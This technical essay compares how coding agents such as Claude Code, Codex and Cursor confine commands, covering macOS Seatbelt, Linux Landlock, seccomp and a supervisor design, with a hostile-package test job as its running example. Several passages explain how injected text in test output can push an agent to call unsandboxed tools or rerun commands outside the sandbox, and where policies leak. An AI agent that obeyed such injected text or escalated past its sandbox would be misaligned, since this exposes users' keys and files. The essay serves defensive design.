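Each vendor now offers a way to limit what sandboxed commands can read. Claude Code has an optional setting, `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, that hides home directories and mounted volumes from these commands but leaves the working directories readable. Users can also list individual credential files and environment variables to hide.

Codex has permission profiles, which combine file and network rules under one name and were still in beta in July 2026. OpenAI's *Permissions* gives an example that blocks reads everywhere on the disk except the project and a set of paths called :minimal, which contains common tools. Cursor added a similar Workspace setting in October 2026. It lets commands read the project, any paths the user has listed, and the system libraries, compilers and certificates that common tools need. Commands can read only one file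 in ~/.ssh, known_hosts, which lists servers the user has connected to.

Any of these settings would protect the SSH key and payroll in the test job. Two vendors have written a general list of system paths, so an allow list for reading seems practical for ordinary builds. Tools that keep caches or settings in the home folder will need extra entries.

Rules about paths can still grant more, or block less, than a user expects:

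- In Cursor, a user can allow reads of ~/notes/*.md. The agent's own file tool gets only the matching files, but sandboxed commands can't use patterns, so they get the whole notes folder.
- In Codex, a profile can deny every .env file, where developers often keep passwords. On Linux, Codex may have to find the matching files before the sandbox starts, so it could miss a file that appears later or lies deeper than the search limit.
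- A Codex profile has no effect if any loaded configuration file still contains the older sandbox_mode setting, unless an administrator manages the profiles.

A Capsicum descriptor for a single file avoids the first two problems, because it involves no pattern.

A project can also change the policy meant to contain it. Cursor combines a settings file in the project with the user's own, and the project's read setting overrides the user's unless a team administrator has imposed one. A repository that Ana downloads could therefore restore read access to her disk after she had turned it off. Claude Code doesn't let a project turn off file isolation, but it does let a project list commands to run outside the sandbox. Those commands are subject to the usual approvals, and Claude Code doesn't accept the list if an administrator or a startup setting has made the sandbox compulsory.

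### Tools and commands outside the sandbox

The sandbox policies mainly cover shell commands. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, so the Read tool may still open a file that Ana has hidden from sandboxed commands, and her list of permitted hosts doesn't limit the WebFetch tool. Hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points, have the user's full access. So do local MCP servers, which are programs that give the agent extra tools.

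Codex covers slightly more. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, its limits apply to built-in file operations as well as commands, but MCP servers and connections to other apps have their own controls. Cursor's read setting also covers the agent's own file reads and searches. In Auto-review, Cursor's recommended mode, a classifier (a second, smaller model) judges whether MCP calls and web fetches are safe, unless the user has already allowed them.

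A hostile package in the test job can't call these tools directly, because only the model can. But the model reads the tests' output, so the package can print text intended to make the model call a tool that the sandbox doesn't cover.

Some shell commands run outside the sandbox because the user has made an exception. Claude Code users can exclude commands such as docker compose, which doesn't work inside the sandbox. Codex users can write rules that let commands that start with given text run outside it. According to Cursor's documentation in May 2026, commands on the user's allowlist skipped the sandbox and ran immediately. These exceptions depend only on the command's text, but docker compose, for example, takes its instructions from a project file that the agent can edit. Approving a command by its text therefore doesn't limit what the command does, which is the problem that led Cursor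 to build a sandbox.

### Retries without the sandbox

When the sandbox makes a command fail, the agent can propose rerunning it outside the sandbox. Who decides whether to allow this depends on the product and its mode.

| Product and mode | Who approves a run outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual or acceptEdits | The user |
| Claude Code, auto | A classifier |
| Claude Code, bypassPermissions | Nobody, and the command runs |
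| Claude Code, dontAsk | Nobody, and Claude Code refuses |
| Codex, on-request | The user, or a reviewer agent if the user has chosen one |
| Codex, never | Nobody, and Codex keeps to the limits already set |
| Cursor, Auto-review | A classifier, or the user if the agent persists after a refusal |
| Cursor, Allowlist | The user |
| Cursor, Run Everything | Nobody, because this mode has no sandbox |

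Claude Code's plan mode has separate rules. Gemini CLI's approval modes determine whether a tool call runs at all. In the default mode, the user must approve each call. AUTO_EDIT approves edits automatically, and YOLO approves every call automatically.

In Claude Code, an existing permission rule can also approve the retry. Suppose Ana has allowed all curl commands, expecting them to run in the sandbox. The same rule lets a failed curl command run again outside the sandbox without a prompt.

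Automatic reviewers reduce the risk but don't remove it. The Codex reviewer denies actions it rates as critical risks, and an action doesn't run if its review fails or times out. Cursor's classifier can read a script before judging the command that runs it, but Cursor warns that the classifier makes mistakes. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's auto mode catches about 83% of "overeager behaviors" before they happen.

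A sandboxed command can't lift its own restrictions, but if it fails, the agent can retry it in a new process with the user's full access, even if the command needed only one more folder. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can lead to such a retry. A Capsicum launcher also keeps its user's full access, so it would have the same weakness if it reran failed commands unconfined at a model's request. Zed's agent has to specify which extra privileges it is requesting and why, and it can't request write access to .git. Claude Code users can turn off unsandboxed retries by setting allowUnsandboxedCommands to false.

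### How many agents use a sandbox

Operating-system sandboxes are still uncommon among coding agents. Barbaste and colleagues studied eleven agents, but not Cursor. Codex and Gemini CLI have built their own sandboxes, and Claude Code can use one from a separate Anthropic package. OpenHands, Mini-SWE-Agent and Hermes can run commands in containers or similar environments, and Mini-SWE-Agent also supports bubblewrap. Mistral Vibe, Pi, OpenCode, Aider and OpenClaw have no built-in isolation.

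Some agents lack a native sandbox partly because building one takes thousands of lines of code. But Hermes has about 642,000 lines and still has no operating-system isolation of its own. Its developers put their effort into scanning for hostile text and blocking dangerous commands.

Pi has no built-in sandbox. Its developers argue that a partial one inside the agent's process "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Pi's tools run with the user's full permissions, and users who want isolation can add an extension, such as one that uses Anthropic's package or a small virtual machine. The risk of misunderstanding is real, because a developer who turns on Claude Code's sandbox might reasonably but wrongly assume that it hides SSH keys. But this is a better reason to explain a sandbox's limits than to leave it out, since a sandbox also protects against accidental deletions.

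### The test job under the defaults

In a new installation, Claude Code prompts Ana before running the test command. If she approves it, the command runs with all her access, because the sandbox is off by default. If she has turned on the sandbox in auto-allow mode, the command normally starts without a prompt, and Claude Code prompts her about the registry when the command first tries to connect to it.

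Codex has the strictest default network policy of the three. It runs the tests in its sandbox with no network, so the package download fails. Ana can approve an escalation, which runs the command outside the sandbox policy, or turn on network access in the settings. Turning on network access makes Codex the most open of the three, because sandboxed commands then have unrestricted internet access unless she also turns on a separate proxy feature.

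Cursor's built-in list covers the popular registries, so the download can succeed inside the sandbox, but it may still cause an interruption. In the Cursor forum thread *Auto-Run network access sandbox.json + Defaults seems to not be working*, a May 2026 reply explains that the model requests general network access without knowing which domains are on the list. Cursor then treated the request as needing approval.

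In Gemini CLI's default mode, Ana approves the test command first, and the policy for that mode sets its paths and hosts.

Suppose the command is running in Claude Code's, Codex's or Cursor's sandbox and one of the packages is malicious. The package can't change Ana's startup file or payroll, because both are outside the project. It can read payroll and the SSH key if it knows their paths, but it can send them only to hosts the sandbox allows. Claude Code allows the registry, Codex allows no hosts until Ana turns on network access, and Cursor allows nearly 100 domains.

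A repository that Ana creates next week will be readable immediately but not writable. Permissions are also broader than Capsicum's and usually last longer. Most cover a folder or a host and last for a whole session or until somebody edits the settings, although Claude Code's auto mode can allow access to a host for a single command. The programs acting for the test command now also include the agent, which can ask to rerun the command with all of Ana's access.

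## macOS Seatbelt: written profiles checked by the kernel

Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI can all confine commands with Seatbelt, a sandbox built into macOS. The agent supplies a profile that lists what a command may do, and the kernel checks the command's requests against it. The command still opens files by path, so shells and compilers work without modification, unlike in Capsicum's capability mode.

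### Origins in FreeBSD

Seatbelt runs on the TrustedBSD MAC Framework, which Robert Watson wrote for FreeBSD before he led the work on Capsicum. FreeBSD first shipped the framework in 2003. MAC stands for mandatory access control, meaning rules that bind every program regardless of what a file's owner has permitted. The framework has no policy of its own because, as Watson (2013) explains in *A Decade of OS Access-Control Extensibility*, researchers had proposed many security models and nobody agreed on one. The kernel calls the framework at about 250 points, for example just before writing to a file, and the framework checks the installed policy modules. The operation fails if any module denies it. An "allow" in a Seatbelt profile therefore lifts only Seatbelt's own restriction, and Unix permissions still apply.

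Apple also considered intercepting system calls on their way into the kernel. Watson had shown that a program can evade this kind of check by changing a call's arguments after the interceptor has checked them and before the kernel uses them. The MAC Framework makes its checks inside the kernel while the file is locked. Apple accepted the argument and released OS X Leopard with the framework and a Sandbox module in October 2007. By 2016 the module used more than 130 of the framework's hooks (Levin, 2016, *The Apple Sandbox*).

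### From text to decision

Apple has not published the Sandbox module's source code. Blazakis (2011), in *The Apple Sandbox*, worked out what happens to a profile by taking the compiled programs apart:

1. The agent passes the profile and the command to sandbox-exec, a command-line tool that comes with macOS.
2. A library compiles the profile. The rule language is a dialect of the programming language Scheme, and the library contains a small Scheme interpreter. It produces a table with an entry for each kind of operation, such as reading a file's contents. OS X 10.6.4 had 59 of them.
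3. The kernel attaches the table to the process as a label.
4. sandbox-exec starts the command, which inherits the label, as does every process that the command starts.
5. When one of these processes attempts an operation that the module covers, the kernel calls the module. The module finds the operation's entry and tests the details, such as the file's path, against the rules there.

The interpreter runs outside the kernel, which only follows the finished table. Within an entry, the first matching test decides the result. If none matches, the decision can pass to a more general operation, and eventually to the default rule. The order is reversed in the profile's text, where the later of two matching rules for the same operation wins.

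### A profile for the test job

On a Mac, Ana's project would be in /Users/ana/app. This simplified profile covers the test job:

```scheme
(version 1)
(deny default)
(allow process-fork process-exec* sysctl-read)
(allow file-read-metadata)
(allow file-read* (subpath "/usr") (subpath "/bin") (subpath "/System")
                  (subpath "/Library/Developer"))
(allow file-read* file-write* (subpath (param "PROJECT")))
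(deny file-write* (subpath (param "GIT")))
(allow mach-lookup (global-name "com.apple.system.logger"))
(allow network-outbound (remote ip "localhost:8080"))
```

A subpath rule covers a folder and everything beneath it. The agent supplies PROJECT and GIT (the project's .git folder) as parameters on the command line, so the same profile works for any project. The metadata rule lets the command check whether a file exists and how large it is without reading its contents. Real tools would need more rules, including one for a temporary directory.

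When the test runner opens tests/run.c, the kernel follows any symbolic links to find the file's real location. It then calls the Sandbox module, which allows the read because the file is inside PROJECT. If a hostile package tries to open Ana's SSH key, no read rule matches, so the default denies the read and the package gets the error "Operation not permitted". The package can't use a link inside app to reach payroll either, because the module checks payroll's real location.

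On a Mac, /var is a symbolic link to /private/var, so a rule that names /var may never match. *seatbelt.rs*, a 2025 copy of the code that generates Codex's profiles, resolves each folder's path before using it in a rule. When a denied path passes through a symbolic link, Anthropic's sandbox also denies the real location.

If the compiler writes its output to app/build, the PROJECT rule allows it. A write to app/.git matches both that rule and the one after it, and the later rule denies it. The startup file matches neither rule, so the default applies again.

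The profile permits connections only to port 8080 on Ana's machine, where the agent's sandbox proxy would listen, so a direct connection to the registry fails. Seatbelt's rules can't identify a remote host by name, so without a proxy Ana would have to open the network to every host to reach one. Claude Code's sandbox likewise blocks every connection except the one to its proxy. Tools that ignore the proxy settings, such as most database clients, can't connect even to a host Ana has allowed.

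Seatbelt typically checks access when a process acquires a resource, not at every later use. Chromium's *The Mac Sandbox* notes that a process can keep using a file descriptor it already had open, even if the profile would now stop it from opening that file. Watson's framework lets each module decide whether to check later uses. Its write check receives the credentials of both the process that opened the file and the one writing to it, and a module that checks only the opener's credentials is treating the descriptor as a capability. An agent could therefore open one file and pass the descriptor to a command, much as a Capsicum launcher does. It must also close any files the command shouldn't have, because the profile won't stop the command from using them.

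### Allow first or deny first

A profile can also begin with `(allow default)`, as in Blazakis's example, which permits everything except reading one file. Such a profile is a deny list, so it permits any operation its author forgot and any that Apple adds later. A profile that begins with `(deny default)` blocks both kinds of operation, even when harmless programs need them.

All three agents now use profiles that deny access by default. The simplified Codex profile in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) starts with `(deny default)` and then allows all reading. The generator in *seatbelt.rs* adds a write rule for each permitted folder, excluding .git, and adds network rules only if the policy grants network access. Anthropic documents the same kind of design for Claude Code, whose sandbox blocks network connections and requests to other applications unless a setting permits them.

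Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* describes a default Seatbelt profile, permissive-open, that denies any operation it doesn't explicitly allow. It limits writes to the project but allows broad reading and network access. An earlier version allowed most things other than writes outside the project. Gemini CLI has five other built-in profiles. The two whose names begin with "strict" also restrict reading, and one of them sends network traffic through a proxy.

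The opening line doesn't reliably show what a command can read. `(allow file-read*)` names no folder, so it allows reading the whole disk, just as `(allow default)` would. In these profiles, denying by default mainly protects against other operations, such as messages to system services. Seatbelt can restrict reading too, as the profile for the test job does. When a Codex user turns on restricted reading, OpenAI adds a selected list of macOS paths instead of opening all of `/System`.

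### System services and Apple Events

Mac programs do much of their work by sending messages to system services, separate processes that manage things like fonts, logging and the calendar. The messages travel through Mach ports, which are close to capabilities. The kernel records which processes may send to a port, and a process can't gain that right by guessing a number.

But a process usually obtains a port by name. It gives the service's name to launchd, the program that keeps track of services, and launchd returns the port. Watson describes how launchd on Apple's system consults the kernel before returning the port. Seatbelt can then refuse the lookup unless the profile has a mach-lookup rule for that name. A profile for a Mac program must therefore list services as well as files. The services are much harder to identify, because Apple's own libraries contact them on the program's behalf.

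For years, Chromium's developers avoided this problem by letting the browser's helper processes start unsandboxed, collect whatever resources the libraries needed, and then apply the profile. *Mac Sandbox V2 Design Doc*, by kerrnel and rsesek, explains why they stopped. The set of resources changed with every macOS release, so a new release could expose more of the system to an attacker without the developers knowing. They now list every service and apply the profile at the start for all processes except the one that handles graphics. They accept a greater risk that an Apple update will break the browser in return for knowing what the sandboxed processes can reach.

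That trade is worse for a coding agent, because its vendor can't test every tool a project might use against each macOS release. Anthropic says that gh, gcloud and terraform may fail to verify certificates under Seatbelt, and that text a command copies may not reach the clipboard. Its usual remedy for the certificate failures is to run the tool outside the sandbox. So if the profile leaves out one service a tool needs, the tool may end up with all of Ana's access.

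Codex could grant some services separately. Mintlify's page on its architecture lists these settings, among others:

| Setting | What it adds to the profile |
|---|---|
| Calendar | Lookup of the service com.apple.CalendarAgent |
| Accessibility | Lookup of the service com.apple.axserver |
| Automation, on | Apple Events to applications generally |
| Automation, with a list | Apple Events to the listed applications only |

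Programs use Apple Events to send each other commands, such as opening a document. The `open` command and AppleScript, Apple's scripting language, depend on them. Claude Code's sandbox blocks Apple Events by default, which also breaks some logins that open a web browser. A user can permit them with the setting `allowAppleEvents`, but Anthropic warns that this "removes code-execution isolation". A sandboxed command could then launch other applications outside the sandbox without a prompt. It could also send scripts to running applications, though macOS prompts the user for consent to that.

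An application that a command launches this way has Ana's full access and runs outside the command's profile. The application is a deputy in Hardy's sense, so this one setting can undo careful file rules. Claude Code ignores the setting in a project's own files, so a repository that Ana downloads can't turn it on. Anthropic suggests excluding `open` from the sandbox instead, which puts each use of it through the normal approval process. That is safer only if Ana checks what she approves, because `open` can launch any file, including one that the agent wrote.

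Codex's list of applications is a better design because permission to control Notes does not let a command control the terminal. That permission still covers everything a script can do through Notes, whereas a Capsicum descriptor could grant access to one document.

### A deprecated tool and an undocumented language

Apple's manual page marks sandbox-exec as deprecated. In March 2026, the open-source project Gas Town found that the tool still ran without warnings and that macOS came with more than 100 profiles of its own. Gas Town expects the kernel part to survive because Apple's services depend on it. That seems right, but Apple could still remove the command-line tool or change the rule language without notice. Other vendors have accepted the same risk. North Pole Security's *Sandbox Rules* describes a product for managing company Macs that can require a program to run under a Seatbelt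 profile.

The lack of documentation affects the agents more immediately. In 2011, Blazakis found that the public manual named five ready-made profiles but did not explain how to write another. Apple's own profile files carried a warning that the rules were a private interface. In January 2025, kerrnel and rsesek reported that the language still had no official documentation, and they wrote a short guide for other engineers.

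Developers therefore write profiles by trial and error. The security firm Trail of Bits recommends starting with a minimal profile, running the program and revising the rules until it works. Chromium and Codex can log the operations that Seatbelt refuses, but Chromium's guide warns against allowing everything in the log. The developer may instead be able to change the program so it no longer needs a blocked resource, or have a process outside the sandbox handle the request. An agent's vendor can't rewrite the compilers its users run, so it will more often have to loosen the profile.

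Apple directs developers to App Sandbox, which uses the same kernel module but takes its permissions from a list the developer signs into the application. Apple has required it for Mac App Store applications since 2012. It suits a finished application better than it suits an agent that needs new limits for each project. In June 2025 Apple released Containerization, which runs each Linux container on a Mac in its own small virtual machine. It can run Ana's tests if they work on Linux, but it can't confine a Mac compiler, so it doesn't replace sandbox-exec.

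### Extensions and file pickers

Seatbelt can also grant access through sandbox extensions, which resemble capabilities more closely than profile rules do. A sandbox extension is a token for a particular file, folder or service. A process outside the sandbox can issue one and pass it to a sandboxed process, which presents it to the kernel to gain access. The kernel signs the token, so the sandboxed process can't forge one. The profile must also contain a rule that accepts such tokens. One of Chromium's profiles, for example, lets a process read files for which it holds the extension com.apple.app-sandbox.read, which it needs for downloaded fonts. WebKit, Safari's browser engine, uses extensions in the same way for some service lookups.

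Mac users grant extensions without noticing when they choose files in an App Sandbox application's file-picking window. The window is a powerbox, like the one Watson and colleagues described for Capsicum. It issues an extension that grants access to the chosen file, so the developer doesn't have to predict which files the user will want.

An extension works more like a new entry in a running process's allow list than like a descriptor, because the process still opens the file by path after presenting the token. But the entry can cover a single file, and it comes from a process that had the access and explicitly passed it on.

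The agents' file rules fix a list of folders before the command starts and include no rule for extensions. Adding one would not be enough, because a compiler expects to find its files by path and has no code for accepting a token. Apple's application libraries handle tokens for programs with windows, but command-line tools don't use those libraries.

Codex has removed one use of extensions. In *feat*, a note on a change to the Codex profile, jif-oai explains that commands needed an extension to control the terminal they were running in, and that interactive programs such as the Python prompt didn't work properly without one. Codex now lets a command control any terminal whose descriptor it already holds. jif-oai acknowledges that a command could misuse a terminal descriptor it had inherited by accident, but considers the risk acceptable because Codex doesn't give commands other users' terminals.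 This is reasoning about capabilities, since the protection comes from which descriptors the command receives and not from the profile.

### The test job under Seatbelt

Under the short profile for the test job, a hostile package can read and change the project, apart from .git, and read the system's compilers and libraries. It can't read the SSH key or payroll, or change the startup file. Before any rule grants access, the command has only processor time, memory and the descriptors it inherited.

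A command that finds the path to payroll in a log file can use it to access payroll under the agents' default profiles, but not under the short profile. Under either kind of profile, a process can access anything the rules permit just by naming it. Permissions apply to the whole process, so Hardy's compiler could make the same mistake inside Seatbelt.

A rule can be as narrow as one file or one named service. The agent supplies a profile each time it starts a command, so a permission could end with that command, although the agents usually keep permissions for longer. The short profile will block any repository that Ana creates next week. It and the default profiles will block any new system service until somebody lists it.

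Seatbelt can let more programs act for a command than Capsicum does. On FreeBSD, these could be just a launcher and a Casper service. On a Mac, they include every service the profile allows and, if the user permits Apple Events, other applications. Claude Code's `allowLocalBinding` setting adds any program that accepts connections on Ana's machine. Anthropic warns that a program that doesn't require a password, such as a debugger, could then act for the command outside the sandbox.

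macOS does give services a way to avoid becoming confused deputies. Blazakis found a system call through which one process can check whether another process's profile would permit an operation. A service that uses it before opening a file for a client can refuse anything the client couldn't have opened itself. But each service's programmer has to remember to make the check, whereas a client that passes a descriptor has already shown that it has the access.

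## Linux Landlock and seccomp: restrictions a process places on itself

A Linux program can restrict its own access with Landlock, a kernel feature that limits which files it can open and which network ports it can use. Launchers often pair it with seccomp, an older feature that blocks chosen system calls. Neither needs administrator rights, and a process can't lift either restriction after applying it. Codex's first Linux sandbox used both.

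A Landlock launcher opens directories in advance, much as a Capsicum launcher does. The confined command still opens files by path, as it would under Seatbelt, so shells and compilers work unmodified.

### Building a rule set

Mickaël Salaün maintains Landlock and writes its documentation. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, gives its goal as the restriction of "ambient rights". In the test job, Ana's agent would first create a child process, which would then restrict itself and start the tests. In this pseudocode, READ, WRITE and RUN each stand for several finer rights:

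```text
rules = create_ruleset(handled: READ, WRITE, RUN, CONNECT_TCP)

usr = open("/usr")
app = open("/home/ana/app")
add_rule(rules, usr, READ + RUN)
add_rule(rules, app, READ + WRITE + RUN)
add_rule(rules, port 443, CONNECT_TCP)

set no_new_privs
restrict_self(rules)
run the tests
```

The first line declares which kinds of action the rule set handles. The kernel denies a handled action unless a rule permits it, but doesn't restrict actions that the launcher leaves out. If the launcher didn't declare WRITE, the tests could change Ana's startup file. Salaün chose this design so that adding a new kind of restriction to the kernel can't break existing programs.

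The launcher then adds the exceptions. A file rule takes a descriptor for an open file or directory, and a rule for a directory covers everything beneath it. The rule attaches to the directory itself, so it also applies if a bind mount makes the directory available at a second path.

The no_new_privs setting stops a process from gaining rights by running a program such as sudo, which normally runs as root. Salaün warns that without this setting, such a program could run with root's powers under restrictions it wasn't designed for, and become a confused deputy. Landlock therefore requires the setting unless the process already has administrator powers.

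The restrict_self call applies the rules permanently. Every process the child starts inherits them, and they stay in force if the child replaces itself with another program.

A restriction that a program places on itself is only as trustworthy as the code that applies it. In 2024, a maintainer hid a backdoor in the compression tool XZ Utils, and one of the malicious changes sabotaged the tool's own Landlock support, according to the Landlock project's newsletter. The test job avoids this problem because the launcher applies the rules before any of the packages' code runs.

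### How rules combine

Within one rule set, the kernel allows an action on a file if any rule for the file or a directory above it grants that action. A process can apply up to 16 rule sets, and every one of them must grant the action. If Ana's test runner applied a second rule set that let a compiler read app but granted no other file access, the compiler would lose its write access and all access to /usr. As in Capsicum, a program can remove rights but never add them, so it can confine its children without knowing how its own launcher has confined it.

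Because rights depend on a file's location, moving a file could change them. The kernel refuses a move that would give the process more rights to the file. Landlock's first version refused every move between directories, which would have broken many build tools.

Salaün records one fault of this kind, in which moving a directory out of a bind mount could widen access to it. The kernel now prevents this by checking the rules from both the original location and the mount. Capsicum's developers also had trouble with moving directories, so they originally banned "..".

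### What each version covers

The first version of Landlock controlled only files, and its developers have added other resources a few at a time.

| Landlock version | Linux release | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.13 | Reading, writing, running, creating and deleting files |
| 2 | 5.19 | Controlled moves and links between directories |
| 3 | 6.2 | Truncating files |
| 4 | 6.7 | Connecting to and listening on TCP ports |
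| 5 | 6.10 | Special commands to devices |
| 6 | 6.12 | Signals to outside processes, and abstract UNIX sockets |
| 7 | 6.15 | Settings for logging refused actions |
| 8 | 7.0 | Restricting all of a process's threads at once |
| 9 | 7.1 | UNIX sockets that have a path |
| 10 | 7.2 | UDP ports |
| 11 | 7.3 | Setting no_new_privs in the same call |
| 12 | 7.4 (test releases) | Using namespaces and Linux's CAP_ flags |

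Salaün's *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.3-rc1* (2026) introduced the change that defines Landlock version 11, the newest version in a finished kernel at the start of December 2026. Version 12 should follow with Linux 7.4, whose second test release Torvalds announced on 8 November in *Linux 7.4-rc2* (2026).

Some older gaps in Landlock were serious. Many background services accept connections from programs on the same machine through a UNIX socket that has a path. Before version 9, a rule set could not stop a command from connecting to such a service, which might then use Ana's full access on the command's behalf. Before version 10, a command that Landlock had barred from every TCP port could still send data out over UDP.

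Network rules still specify only a port, not a machine. The test job's rule for port 443, the standard port for secure websites, permits connections to the registry but also to any other server that uses that port. A sandbox proxy doesn't fix this by itself. If the proxy listens on port 8080 of Ana's machine, a rule for port 8080 also permits connections to that port on every other machine, whereas the Seatbelt profile could specify localhost.

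Developers may not have a recent kernel. Salaün advises programs to check which version of Landlock is available and drop any restrictions that version doesn't support. That makes sense for an application where partial protection is better than none. It is worse for a coding agent, because on a kernel older than 6.7 the launcher would run the tests with no network restriction. Ana might assume she had one, so the agent should at least warn her.

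Even version 12 of Landlock can't restrict several actions on files, including checking a file's size (stat) and changing its permissions (chmod) or owner (chown). The tests run under Ana's account, so a hostile package could detect that payroll exists and change the permissions on its files, but couldn't read or alter their contents. Landlock also doesn't limit processor time or memory.

### What seccomp can see

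With seccomp, a process gives the kernel a small filter program to run before each system call. The filter can allow the call, make it fail, end the process or refer the decision to another program. The original seccomp, in Linux 2.6.12, allowed only a handful of calls. Linux 3.5 added programmable filters, which Chrome, Firefox and the main container systems now use (Brandt, Morris and colleagues, *Locking Down Science Gateways with Landlock and Seccomp*, 2025, revised 2026).

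A filter sees the number that identifies the call and the arguments in the processor's registers. That is enough for some decisions but not others:

```c
socket(AF_INET, SOCK_DGRAM, 0);       /* three numbers: filter can refuse UDP */
openat(dir, "tests/run.c", O_RDONLY); /* path is a memory address to the filter */
```

The filter can detect that the second call would open a file for reading, but not which file. The register holds only the address of the path in the command's memory, and the filter can't read the memory at that address. Reading it would be unsafe anyway, because another thread could change the path after the check. Apple rejected system-call interception for the same reason. Landlock avoids the problem by checking access inside the kernel, after the kernel has found the file.

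Landlock and seccomp work well together because Landlock limits which files a command may open, and seccomp blocks system calls that a build doesn't need, such as those that mount file systems.

Landlock can't restrict chmod, and seccomp can only block it for all files or none. Builds use chmod to make scripts executable, so a launcher would probably have to allow it. A read-only mount, which bubblewrap can set up, would protect the files outside the project.

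User namespace creation was another such gap. An ordinary process can create a user namespace and receive all of root's CAP_ flags inside it. These flags don't give it root's power over the rest of the machine, but they let it reach kernel code that is normally closed to it and may have bugs. The clone3 call, which starts a process and can create a namespace at the same time, takes its options through a memory address, so a seccomp filter can't examine them. *[PATCH v3 00/12] Landlock*, a proposal from July 2026, points out that the kernel makes no capability check of its own here. Landlock version 12 adds the missing control.

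### The science-gateway audit

To protect science gateways, websites where researchers run scientific programs on shared computers, Brandt and colleagues added Landlock and seccomp to three large astrophysics programs. Programs on these gateways often read large, complicated files from unvetted users, and their developers are usually scientists first and programmers second.

These programs connect to other machines when they start and need no new connections afterwards. The team therefore had each program restrict itself after it had connected but before it read the user's files. A sandbox that a launcher sets up with namespaces can't do this, because it takes effect before the program starts. Capsicum could, but Brandt and colleagues expected it to require bigger changes to the programs, because they would lose access to paths.

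The team then tried to get around the restrictions by listing forbidden directories, gaining root's powers through sudo and starting a new shell from inside a text editor. The shell started but was still confined, and the other attempts failed. The team found two weaknesses. Landlock did not restrict UDP, which version 10 has since fixed, and a program could probably discover the names of forbidden files by testing whether they existed. Brandt and colleagues conclude that Landlock with seccomp is suitable for safely sandboxing a Linux application.

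The tests don't fully support that conclusion. A few manual attempts are much weaker evidence than the 40-day review of the kernel code behind Capsicum. Some attempts also tested other defenses. The container's no-new-privileges setting stopped at least one use of sudo. The team credits Landlock with blocking a change to the sudo program's permissions, but Salaün lists chmod among the calls that Landlock can't restrict. Ordinary Unix permissions, which stop users from changing root's files, are a likelier explanation.

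The audit is more useful on the risks that remain, including two kernel flaws from 2026 that let an attacker alter the kernel's cached copy of any file the attacker could read. Landlock can't prevent this, but a policy that lets the agent read fewer files would give such an attack fewer targets, which is another reason not to let agents read the whole disk. Brandt and colleagues also warn about policy mistakes, such as making a folder writable when other programs load libraries from it.

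### A protected folder inside a writable one

Git, the version-control program, keeps a project's history and settings in its .git folder, along with scripts that it runs automatically. An agent should therefore let the tests write to /home/ana/app but only read /home/ana/app/.git. The obvious Landlock rules are these:

```text
add_rule(rules, app,      READ + WRITE)
add_rule(rules, app/.git, READ)
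```

A Landlock rule that grants only READ on .git does not protect it from writes if another rule in the same rule set grants WRITE on its parent directory. Suppose a hostile package tries to change app/.git/config. The kernel looks for rules on the file and on each directory above it, then combines the permissions they grant. The rule for .git grants only READ, but the rule for app grants WRITE, so the kernel allows the change. In the Seatbelt profile, a later "deny" rule protected .git, but Landlock has no "deny" rules.

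Adding a second rule set doesn't help, because it would also have to permit writing in app but not in .git.

The launcher could instead grant write access separately to src, tests and everything else in app except .git. The tests could then change existing files in those folders, but they couldn't create a file or folder directly inside app, because that right has to come from a rule on app, which would also apply to .git. Many builds would fail because they create an output folder directly inside app.

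For the same reason, Landlock can't allow reading all of Ana's home folder except ~/.ssh. A launcher has to list the folders a command may read. This is safer than listing exceptions, but it takes more work to get ordinary tools running.

Codex's original Linux sandbox could make the whole project writable or none of it, but Landlock gave it no way to keep .git read-only inside a writable project. In version 0.115, released in 2026, OpenAI switched to bubblewrap, which gives each command its own view of the file system and can mount .git read-only over the writable project. The need to protect .git is a likely reason for the switch, though perhaps not the only one. Codex still uses seccomp alongside bubblewrap, and the command for testing its Linux sandbox still works under its old name, `codex sandbox landlock`.

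Codex now makes .git read-only even when it is a file that points to a Git directory elsewhere and makes that directory read-only too.

The switch to Bubblewrap made Codex's sandbox harder to run in some places because Bubblewrap depends on namespaces. Codex no longer supports WSL1, the first version of Microsoft's system for running Linux programs on Windows. The sandbox may also fail inside a Docker container that blocks the system calls it needs. In that case, OpenAI advises users to turn off Codex's sandbox and rely on the container for isolation. Landlock doesn't need namespaces, so it could still restrict individual commands in such a container if the kernel supports it.

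### Sandlock: a supervisor for what the kernel can't decide

Landlock can't filter connections by host, and seccomp can't read an address stored in memory. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox for AI agents that fills these gaps with a supervisor, a trusted process outside the sandbox. The kernel enforces the rules that can be set before a command starts, such as which folders it may read. Seccomp passes some of the remaining system calls to the supervisor.

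If Ana permitted only the registry, a connection would work as follows:

1. The test command calls connect with the memory address of its destination.
2. Seccomp pauses the call and notifies the supervisor.
3. The supervisor copies the destination from the command's memory and compares the copy with the permitted hosts.
4. If the host is permitted, the supervisor obtains a duplicate of the command's socket and makes the connection itself, using its own copy of the destination.

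The kernel doesn't read the command's memory again after the check, so a second thread can't affect the call by changing the destination there. The supervisor is a deputy, like Capsicum's Casper services, and applies the limits that Ana set for this command. Programs must be written to use Casper, but a command under Sandlock makes its usual calls.

The supervisor can also tighten the policy while a command is running. In the test job, the package client needs access to the registry, but the tests may not need it. The agent can have Sandlock notify it when the test runner starts, and then withdraw network access. Wang and Zheng warn that recognizing a program by its name is not a boundary, because hostile code can rename a tool or supply its own version. It is safer to run the download and the tests as separate stages with different permissions, which Sandlock also supports.

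Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock's overhead on a workstation with a six-core AMD processor:

| Measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a trivial command | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 44 times as long as Sandlock |
| Redis write requests per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the unsandboxed rate |
| Sending a short message and getting a reply, through the supervisor | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs (no supervisor) |

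The difference in startup time matters if an agent creates a container for each command, since it may run dozens a minute. An agent that keeps one container open would avoid most of that delay. The benchmark with Redis, a database server, also favors Sandlock, because Redis ran under the default static rules, which the kernel enforces without the supervisor. A build that opens thousands of files could be noticeably slower if the user set Sandlock to hold file changes for approval, because by default the supervisor then handles each open.

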